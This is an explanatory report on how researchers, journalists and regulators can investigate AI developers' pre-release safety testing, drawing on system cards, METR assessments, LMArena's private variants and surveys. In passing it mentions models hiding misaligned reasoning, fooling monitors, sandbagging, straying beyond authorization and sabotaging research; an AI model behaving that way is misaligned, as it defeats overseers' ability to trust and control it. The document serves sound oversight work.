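# How outsiders can find out what testing AI developers do before release when it is not published

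## What developers test before release, what they publish and what is left to find out

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before its developer releases it to users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do much of this testing themselves and bring in outside organisations for some of it. They report part of the work in a system card (some companies call it a model card), a document they publish with the model. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6, a family of models from mid-2026, as a detailed report of what it did before deployment to understand and reduce the models' risks.

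System cards can be long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tests of the most dangerous abilities start on page 71. But the developer chooses what to include. Some facts may be recorded only inside the company, or only remembered by the people who were there, such as how long the testers worked, which version of the model they had and whether anyone argued for a delay. Researchers, journalists, regulators and auditors can find out some of this, but they first need to know what kinds of test exist and which facts about them are missing.

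### The kinds of test

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do serious harm if someone asked it to, or if it tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. OpenAI compares the results with thresholds called High and Critical. Refusals would hide what a model can do, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request.

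Safeguard tests check whether a model's refusals can be bypassed. Testers try jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of refusing) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model reads while it works). OpenAI tried both on GPT-6 Astra, including jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation.

Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it. OpenAI tested whether Astra obeyed restrictions, heeded warnings and told users the truth about its coding work. In one test, the model was stuck on hard hacking problems and could reach a honeypot, a planted opportunity it was supposed to leave alone. OpenAI also replayed the kind of work its staff give to Codex, its coding agent, to forecast how the model might misbehave in use.

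Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weak points, though people use the word loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves it for stress-testing particular safeguards, and uses "expert probing" for sessions in which specialists try their own scenarios on a model and fill in surveys about it. A journalist who asks OpenAI how many biologists red-teamed a model could therefore get a truthful "none" even if a panel of biologists had tested it.

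Expert probing is one of the three forms of outside testing that OpenAI describes. Another is independent evaluation, where an outside assessor (a person or body that the developer does not employ) applies its own methods to an early version of the model. The third is methodology review, where assessors examine the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI chose methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its experiments tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model into something dangerous, and few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment to test this. Over several weeks, the reviewers examined the experiments and recommended changes. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others, so in this case outsiders can see what the review changed.

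More often, the contract limits what outsiders see. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and submit publications to the company for approval. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, "Confidential Information" covers the terms of the agreement and whatever the assessor produces using an unreleased model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the result. That may well be true, but readers of an approved report cannot tell what an earlier draft contained.

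Assessors can avoid these terms by waiting for the release and testing the public model, but they see less that way. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, labels its evaluations by whether the company took part. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of METR's evaluations, of which 12 were partnerships. The other three, done without company involvement, all tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

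### Between training and release

In practice, training, testing and release overlap. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and testers may receive an early one. OpenAI continued testing GPT-5.6 during a limited preview, when some outside partners already had access.

The larger complication is internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff, often well before the public hears of it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the word "exclusively". They include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models,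 even if customers can use it too. Because their definition is broader, a company can honestly answer a question about "internal models" in two different ways, depending on which definition it has in mind.

Some of the risk from a model arises before its release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which METR published in January 2025, argues that thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, that employees can misuse it, and that an AI agent with aims of its own could sabotage research from within. A test that the developer finishes the day before launch does nothing to reduce these risks before then. METR thinks pre-deployment testing is probably necessary, but it wants developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. An outsider who learns only that a test took place "before deployment" therefore doesn't know whether it came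 early enough to address the risks that arise before release.

Outsiders also have much less evidence at this stage. As Kwon and Casper point out, a public release generates user reports, press coverage and independent research, and internal use does not. Staff may also be using a different version from the public one, with fewer safeguards, and it may be able to access the company's code and be allowed to launch training runs.

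Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about these models. On capabilities, they want the model's relation to public models, its scores on a few benchmarks of research and software engineering, and the share of the company's internal computing used to run it. On usage, they want to know which tasks it does, whether it works without human direction for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They also want developers to describe their safeguards and how they stress-tested them, including whether anyone tried to make the model fool its monitors. On governance, they want to know which uses are prohibited, who has access, and what the company plans to do when it sees worrying behaviour.

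They acknowledge that competitors could infer a company's strategy from its computing budget, or speed up their own work in response, and that details of safeguards could help attackers get round them. They therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or to assessors under non-disclosure agreements, with new benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that this cannot remove the risk that a regulator dislikes what it finds. This seems to be the weak point of any voluntary scheme, since companies have the least reason to volunteer facts that would alarm people. The list also includes test scores and stress tests, but not whether a bad result ever changed a decision.

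METR proposes that developers work with it to produce the evidence, focusing on three questions: what can be learned about a developer's models from its internal incidents (and whether training may be suppressing signs of something worse), whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

### Seven facts about a test

"What testing did they do?" is really several questions, and a company can answer some of them fully while leaving others blank. For any one test there are seven facts to establish:

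1. Whether anyone ran the test.
2. When they ran it, relative to training, internal deployment and release.
3. Which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards and settings.
4. The scope: which tasks and dangers the test covered.
5. The effort: how many people, hours, attempts or how much computing went into it.
6. The result.
7. The effect on the release decision.

The settings used in a test and the effort put into it can change the result a lot. METR estimated in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. For this estimate, the model ran in METR's own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps, with up to 32 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimate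 was under an hour. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks were not identical, but readers who saw only one estimate would judge the model very differently depending on which one they saw.

OpenAI deliberately tests safety and capability at different reasoning settings. In an August update on GPT-5.6, it said it runs safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because most usage is at that setting. It runs capability tests at the highest setting. Both choices are defensible, but a good safety score doesn't show how the model behaves when it thinks for a long time.

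The Claude Mythos 5.2 card, which Anthropic published in autumn 2026, discloses some of the seven facts more fully than others. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which people worked with the model and graders scored their reports. The account confirms that the exercise took place and describes much of its scope and effort. One scenario was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another was about rare earths. Each had 16 participants, with a limit of 16 hours for the task.

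Anthropic also says that no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 in one scenario, 14 in the other) thought they could not have finished in time without the model, though this is their own opinion about a hypothetical. Teams also had problems with the product and its tools, which Anthropic does not necessarily attribute to the model's ability. Scores might have been higher with better tools.

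It is less clear how the results affected the decision. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the second of its biology thresholds. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher score would have led to a different conclusion. This is a serious gap, because if a company never names that score, any result is compatible with the conclusion that the model has not yet crossed the threshold.

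Differences between versions also complicate another part of the same card. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for an internal model, Model 4. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, and METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for accelerating research. Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate leaves no room for confidence in that judgment, because he considers the models reasonably close in capability. They may be, but his argument applies an estimate for one model to another, which a reader could easily miss.

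A summary can give even less detail. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that external testing by METR produced findings consistent with its own assessment. Readers learn from that sentence that METR tested and roughly what it found, but they have to look elsewhere for the version tested, the scope of the testing and the hours spent on it.

On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI clarified in the card's change log which of its alignment evaluations it had constructed after training. The order matters because passing a test that resembles the training shows less about a model than passing an unfamiliar one. OpenAI added in the same update that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

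System cards can also be wrong. Anthropic wrote in the first version of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that, of the data in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, it had trained the model only on the public training set. It had actually used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The error did not invalidate the published scores, which came from a separate set the model had not seen, and Anthropic corrected it in the change log. Because cards can change, it helps to keep dated copies.

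Some statements about the effect of a test are much plainer than Anthropic's on CB-2. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the same blogger, thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. The card's headings also help, because they separate the evaluations OpenAI used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments". But OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model meeting the High threshold for AI self-improvement that it is deploying "externally", which leaves open whether staff had earlier used another model that met it.

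Testing can lead a developer not to release a model at all. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not stay within scope and authorization as well as the company wanted. Developers publish system cards with the models they release, so when they hold a model back, they may not publish an account of the tests that led to the decision.

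Outsiders have begun to compare cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project turns them into trading cards so that people can set models side by side and look for gaps in the reporting. A gap shows only that the company did not publish something, and the company may still have run the test.

### From a vague question to a checkable claim

"Did they test it properly?" is a natural question and a poor one to investigate, because two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about "properly". An inquiry needs checkable claims, statements about testing so specific that a record could confirm or refute them. For the Mythos 5.2 biology exercise they might include these:

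- Anthropic finished the exercise before the first customer had access to the model.
- The participants used the version that Anthropic later released.
- Anthropic had written down, before the exercise began, the score at which it would treat CB-2 as crossed.
- The people who approved the release had seen the graders' scores when they did so.

None of these assumes that anybody did anything wrong, and all of them could be true. The next step is a claim sheet, which sets out for each claim who would know, what record should exist and what would refute it. It is best to fill in the last part before talking to anyone, when there is no favourite answer to protect. For the claim about versions it could look like this:

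| Part of the sheet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The participants in the biology exercise used the version of Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic later released. |
| Who would know | The staff who ran the exercise and the engineers who set up the model for it. Participants may have seen only a name on a screen. |
| Record that should exist | Usage logs with the model's identifier and the session dates; the written protocol; participants' contracts or invoices, for the dates. |
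| What would refute it | A log with another version's identifier, or a session that took place before Anthropic had finished training the released version. |
| What would not refute it | A participant's impression that the public model seems cleverer, or more cautious. |

A refuted claim is not always a sign of a serious problem. METR's early version of Model 3 was stronger at AI research than the released one, so testing it would tend to overstate the danger from that ability. If the early version had been weaker, the mismatch would have been much more worrying.

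For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR put statements of this kind to OpenAI in a new "assurance checklist". METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. In November 2025, METR published a table summarizing OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with METR's assumptions on one side and OpenAI's assertions on the other.

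One assumption was that training had not taught GPT-5 to hide relevant information. OpenAI asserted that the model's relevant capabilities were not artificially suppressed and that there had been no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning traces, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Another assumption was that METR's results were consistent with what OpenAI's researchers knew. OpenAI said that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It also said that the model's capabilities were in line with the growth in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume.

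Some of OpenAI's assurances concerned internal deployment. The company said it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and was not letting it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. It also gave METR confidential information relevant to the forecast of how far its models might advance in six months.

This is a good model for a claim sheet because METR's assessment relies on every assertion. If OpenAI had withheld a tool that made the model far more capable, METR's time horizon estimate would be too low, and its conclusion that further development over the next six months posed low risk would lose part of its support. But the wording is vague. "Known" leaves open who at OpenAI would have to know, "drastically" and "critical" have no stated thresholds, and an engineer glancing at a log once a day might count as "some" oversight. Records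 could refute a narrower claim, for example that a named member of staff approved every change the model made to the company's access controls.

METR says it did not independently verify the assurances and assumed in its assessment that they were true. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the post. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided updated answers to a questionnaire of key claims for the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. To turn the published 2025 table into a full claim sheet, an investigator would have to add who at OpenAI stood behind each answer and which record would support it.

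### Which method reaches which fact

Some of the seven facts are harder to get than others. With an outside assessor's report, a researcher may be able to establish in an afternoon whether a test took place and on which version. The effort spent on a test is harder to establish, because records of the hours worked are scattered and people may have to reconstruct them from memory. The test's effect on a release is probably the hardest, since it depends on what a few people knew and intended on a particular day, and they have the most reason to present the decision well. The costs and delays below are rough estimates for a small research team, and a single helpful source can make any of them wrong.

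| Fact | Methods most likely to reach it | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone ran the test | Assessors' published reports; a questionnaire to the company | Low | Days to weeks |
| When they ran it | Dated outside records, such as saved copies of a card; interviews with staff, checked against those dates | Low to medium | Weeks |
| Which version they tested | Assessors' reports; failing those, access to logs inside the company | Low with a report, high without | Days with a report, months without |
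| Scope | A questionnaire to the company; interviews with the testers | Medium | Weeks to months |
| Effort | A recall questionnaire (fixed questions about past events) to staff and contractors, with a sample checked against time or computing records | Medium to high | Months |
| Result | Access inside the company; legal powers where it refuses | High | Months to years |
| Effect on the release decision | Interviews with people close to the decision; minutes and messages that a court, regulator or legislature obtains | High | Months to years |

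## Records that exist outside the company

An inquiry should start with records that people outside the company already hold, such as leaderboards, assessors' reports, government notices and saved copies of web pages. These records cost little and require no permission, and the company doesn't learn what the investigator is looking for. They rarely show how a test affected a release, but they provide dates and names for later interviews.

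*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists many of the dates on which models were tested and released. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. An interviewer who knows these dates can ask who at OpenAI read METR's results in those six days, instead of only asking whether there was enough time, to which it is easy to answer yes.

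### Unreleased models on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site's operator, LMArena, also lets developers enter unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identifies the owners of many of these models.

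Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. In November 2024 they asked the organisers why a Cohere model was appearing in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. In the discussions that followed, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants of their models.

LMArena publishes data on past battles, but it appears to remove the private models first, so Singh and colleagues made their own record. From January to March 2025 they used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site, about 150 a day. In almost all of them the script sent the models the question "Who are you?", sometimes with a request to name only themselves and their trainer. It then sent a very easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. This kept the study from distorting the rankings, since LMArena discards votes from battles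 in which a model reveals its identity.

Singh and colleagues used the answers to attribute 27 private models to Meta and ten to Google, but could not attribute another 14. A smaller crawl of the site's leaderboard for image tasks found 16 more from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. Meta was about to release Llama 4, and at launch it published the score of only one model.

The count depends on the models' own answers about who made them. For one of the 27, code-named kronus, 73 answers identified it as Meta's. But seven others, all called "unicorn-engine" with a number, had one to four usable answers each. Without those seven, 20 models remain, each with at least eight answers.

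Collecting more answers doesn't help if a model's answers consistently name the wrong developer. LMArena had some experimental systems of its own on the site, and most of them gave answers identifying them as ChatGPT. Singh and colleagues knew about the project, so they attributed these systems to LMArena. Answers from two Nvidia models stated that they were built on Meta's Llama. If another company's model had been built the same way and its answers had mentioned only "Llama", Singh and colleagues would have counted it as Meta's.

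The crawl may also have missed some models. One of Amazon's models usually declined to identify itself and named Amazon only three times. LMArena says it helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models from January 2025 onwards, while the crawl found six. LMArena's period ends later, so the figures may not conflict.

Statements by LMArena, the operator, give some support to the attributions. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* lists several alleged errors but does not include the count of 27 among them. A news article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, quotes LMArena as saying "We helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4", without giving a number.

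TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* reports an objection from an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said the team behind Gemma, Google's family of open models, had sent only one model for testing. He did not dispute the total of ten for Google, and the crawl had also found exactly one Gemma model. Meta did not immediately respond to TechCrunch. It seems safe to say that Meta tested around two dozen unreleased variants, though the exact figure of 27 is less certain.

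The dates also need care, because Singh and colleagues place the 27 models in March alone in one passage and between January and March in another. Their table shows one of them, frost, in battles on 17 February. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, keeps the number 27 but attributes the models to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

Most of the public argument was about whether private testing is unfair. Suppose a developer enters N variants of equal quality and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score S contains some luck, so the best of them will tend to overstate the model's quality:

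E[max(S₁, …, S_N)] > E[S₁], for N ≥ 2.

When Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a Cohere model on LMArena, the copies scored 1069 and 1052. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap and the gap is only noise, but a developer who picks the higher score benefits from that noise. LMArena argues more convincingly that the effect is small. It estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as people vote on the released model. It also objects that Singh and colleagues' much larger estimates come from a simulation in which they chose the amount of variation arbitrarily.

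The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. Singh and colleagues call it unstated and say only some developers seem to have known about it. LMArena says it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. But in the same reply it promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. Perhaps the rules were public but this part was easy to miss.

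The finding is of limited use for learning about safety testing because Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer. A developer could test 27 variants there and check all of them, or none, for dangerous capabilities elsewhere. The crawl showed that tests took place, roughly when, and how many versions were involved, but it identified the versions only by code name. It did not recover the private scores or show how they affected Meta's choice of model.

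TechCrunch reports that the version of Llama 4 that Meta used on Chatbot Arena was tuned for conversation and never released. The version Meta did release performed much worse there. This suggests two questions to ask about any published safety result: how many versions the developer tested, and whether the result belongs to the one it released.

Investigators can repeat this method only where a developer tests in public. Most dangerous-capability tests take place over private connections, which outsiders cannot crawl.

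### How long outside testers get

The best outside records of safety tests are often the assessors' own reports. Miclchen's list covers public statements about how long assessors had to test models before release. The selection below includes tests by METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time stated |
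|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
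| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 researched this list, and miclchen made spot checks and corrections. It is therefore safer to check a figure in the original document before relying on it. The list also leaves out tests whose length nobody published. These may have been shorter or longer, so an average of the figures above would not describe the industry.

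There is also no clear trend in testing time. METR's rose from about a week to three weeks, then fell to two. AISI's fell between two successive Anthropic models, but that is a single comparison. METR's three weeks on GPT-5 can't be usefully compared with SecureBio's eight days on GPT-5.5, because the two groups did different work.

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini may differ only because OpenAI and METR counted differently, since three weeks contain 15 working days. An investigator should rule out this kind of explanation before accusing anyone of an error.

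A period of access can also be longer than the testing done in it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. A researcher who checked only whether Apollo had access would record an outside test and miss that it produced no formal assessment.

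*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the time outside evaluators get with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about one week. With three weeks or less, testers can try basic prompts and existing benchmarks, but usually don't have time to build new tests or rerun failed ones.

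Starting early can let testers do more thorough work, but the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days. The testers may then end up assessing something quite different from the version the developer releases.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues drew on public evaluation reports, existing standards and discussions with experts, which suits their purpose of classifying kinds of access but is not a representative survey. Their evidence that time frames are "often" much shorter than 20 business days comes from companies and evaluators that publish such details. They also assume that the number of testers stays the same, so that a longer period means more hours of expert work. An investigator looking into a real test has to find out how many people took part.

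In July 2026, the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less testing time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers, and its usage limits prevented large or thorough evaluations. A week with tight limits may allow fewer attempts than a day without them.

Axios does not say how many testers it spoke to, or which models they had less time with. People with a complaint are more likely to talk to a reporter, which would make the problem look more common than it is. But testers also have a reason to keep quiet. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on companies for voluntary access and "have to stay on their good side". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes a lopsided power dynamic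 between evaluators and the companies they assess. The Axios article gives good leads for interviews, but it cannot show how much testing periods have shrunk.

Testers' access also varies in how much of the model they can see and use, not only in how long they have it. With what Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues call black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and retrain it on their own data. White-box access gives them full use of the internals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most evaluators get only the same access as the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that few have seen the systems running inside a company.

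It is sometimes easier to find out who tested a developer's models than how long they had. For one developer, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists outside testers and the subjects they covered, including FAR.AI for resistance to jailbreaks and CAISI for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. Outsiders can contact these testers. The longest continuous access any of them had was more than two weeks and at most three, but this maximum does not show how long the others had.

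These records may become harder to compare if outside testing moves into training, because the number of days before release will no longer measure how much time testers had. In *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had named no partner and set no terms of access for this testing.

### Weaker traces

Government institutes confirm that some tests took place, but they often publish only totals. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Outsiders can't tell from that total how many models were tested or how many evaluations came before a release. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it had reported results for four models and conducted "several pre-deployment tests".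 A report on a named model can also help outsiders find out which version was tested, what the tests covered and what they found.

An agreement to test is weaker evidence than a test report. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These show that CAISI can test the companies' models, but an investigator still needs a date and a model name to show that it did.

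Counting tests from public statements can also miss some. An early attempt, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, at first left out the external testing of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The blogger corrected the mistake after a reader pointed it out. It is best to publish such a count as a minimum and invite corrections.

Contractors and red-teamers can describe what they did, for how long and with what instructions, so their accounts are mainly evidence of the scope and effort of testing. The number of red-teamers is a poor measure of effort. AI Lab Watch estimates that outside experts typically spent about ten hours each probing a model, whereas specialist evaluators might use tests that had taken about 10,000 hours to develop. These are the blogger's rough figures from the early days of such testing.

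A contractor may have seen only a small part of the work, and some accounts are too vague to use. A commenter on AI Lab Watch's post who claims to work as an external evaluator in India complains of hardly getting paid, but names no company, model or date. The comment could be a reason to contact the person, but it establishes none of the seven facts about a test. People who write publicly about such work may also be unusually proud of it or angry about it, and those bound by non-disclosure agreements may write nothing.

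Job advertisements can suggest what testing a company plans and when it began preparing. If a developer advertises for someone to build tests of biological risk, it probably intends to run some. But the post may stay empty, the new employee may do something else, or the company may already have a team doing the work. Recruitment dates can also mislead. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, and miclchen rightly does not count this as seven months of access. An advertisement's date, team name and listed tasks are useful for writing interview questions.

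Procurement records are public notices of what governments buy. A notice may name the firm that a government institute hired to build or run tests, along with the dates and the price. These details can help show whether testing took place, when, and how much effort went into it. However, the price may be a maximum that the institute never fully spent, or it may cover several years and models. A contract to build a test also does not show that anyone ran it on a particular model. Purchases by the AI companies themselves do not normally appear in these records.

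The price of a testing contract is a poor guide to how much work the testers did. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that information about a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A cybersecurity test could therefore be expensive because it required a few such purchases, even if little of the money paid for testers' time.

Archived pages show what a company or assessor said on a given date. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many web pages, and investigators can save their own. Comparing copies can reveal a changed result, a deleted name or a new description of the version tested. An archived copy of LMArena's policy from March 2024 would be the obvious place to check whether the policy mentioned multiple variants.

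Archived copies of a page only narrow down when it changed. If a sentence appears in the copy from 3 May but not in the one from 20 May, someone removed it between those dates. The archive cannot show who removed it or why, and the change may be an honest correction. Archives also miss some pages and save others incompletely, so a table that failed to load can look like one the company deleted.

Freedom-of-information requests can obtain unpublished records held by public bodies such as CAISI and AISI, but not a company's own files. Emails between an institute and a developer could show when testers received a model, what they called it and what they agreed to test. Dates, model identifiers and the agreement itself are sensible first requests because officials have less reason to withhold them than results.

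US and UK freedom of information laws both have exemptions for confidential commercial information and national security. The national security exemption may matter more now that CAISI's new agreements allow testing in classified environments. Replies can take months, and the important passages may be blacked out. A heavily redacted email can still establish a date, but guessing at the rest is unwise. If officials say they hold no record, they may have searched for a model's public name when the testers used a code name. A missing record counts as evidence only if somebody should have made and kept one.

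## Questionnaires sent to the companies

When records outside the company don't show what testing it did, an investigator can ask the company. A questionnaire costs little, and because every developer gets the same questions, readers can compare the answers. It also produces official statements that someone can later check against a log or a tester's account. But the company decides whether to answer and how to word its answers.

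### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. Most of the evidence is public, but the institute, a non-profit organisation, also sends the companies a survey about things they tend not to publish. It emailed the latest one on 20 April 2026. The survey, printed in the appendix to the index, has 35 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, seven on external pre-deployment testing, three on internal deployment and nine on safety practices and teams. The appendix gives the total as 34 because it doesn't count a question the institute added about the external testers' independence.

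In its questions about testing, the institute asks who tested the company's most capable public model, how independent the testers were, how much technical access they had and for how long, who could publish the findings, how many queries the testers could send, and whether the company logged their work. Most questions are multiple choice, with room for comments.

Five of the nine companies answered in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) records answers from five of eight companies the previous winter, and the institute's table for summer 2025 has columns for only three.

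| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | No answer | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | Answered | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | No answer |
| Meta | No answer | No answer | Answered |
| DeepSeek | No answer | No answer | No answer |
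| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | No answer | No answer |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | No answer |

Not answering the survey lowers a company's score slightly, because answering is one of the index's 37 indicators. The five companies that answered in 2026 also have the five highest overall scores. Companies with more to show are probably more willing to answer, so this doesn't show that answering raised their scores much. Z.ai, which has answered every time, scored 0.88 on a scale that goes up to 4.3, and Alibaba Cloud, which has never answered, scored 0.87.

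xAI is a good example of what outsiders lose when a company stops answering. In summer 2025 it ticked the box for having no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. That was a frank answer, and the 2026 survey can't show whether it is still true. A company may have reasons for silence that have nothing to do with poor testing, so a missing answer doesn't mean "no".

### Before or after internal use

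The institute asks whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment, which it defines as many teams within the company having access for normal use. Access for teams developing or testing the model does not count.

Five companies returned the survey in 2026, but only two said whether their outside tests finished before or after broad internal deployment. OpenAI said its tests finished after, and Meta said before. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had used outside testers but did not specify the timing. Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests, so the question did not apply.

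Of the nine companies, one says its outside tests came before broad internal use, one says they came later, and one had none. The answer is unknown for the other six, so the number whose outside tests came first could be anywhere from one to seven.

OpenAI's answer is probably the most useful in the survey, because a company has little reason to invent an answer that makes it look worse. OpenAI gave the same answer in winter 2025. The Future of Life Institute, like METR, wants OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use. OpenAI's answer does not establish that staff were using an untested model, because OpenAI may have run its own tests first. The answer also gives no dates, so the outside tests may have started before broad internal use and finished a day after it, or they may have started weeks after it. Meta's answer doesn't include dates either.

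The tables are also easy to misread. Each company has a column, but copying the text out of the PDF drops the many empty cells, so an answer can appear to belong to the wrong company. For 2026, the grading sheets repeat the timing answers under each company's name, which confirms who gave which answer. For the earlier editions, it is safer not to attribute every answer. In winter 2025, OpenAI answered "after", one company answered "before", and another answered "partial", meaning that outside tests of some dangers, such as hacking ability, had come before broad internal use. Two gave no answer. In summer 2025, the three companies gave only two answers, one "partial" and one "after".

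Readers also can't always tell which model an answer is about. The 2026 appendix still lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the models in question, although OpenAI's answers are about GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's refer to Claude Opus 4.7. A similar mismatch occurred the winter before. Anthropic's copy of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) lists Claude 4 Opus as the model, and Anthropic replied with a link to that model's system card, but the published appendix prints the reply under a list that has Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead.

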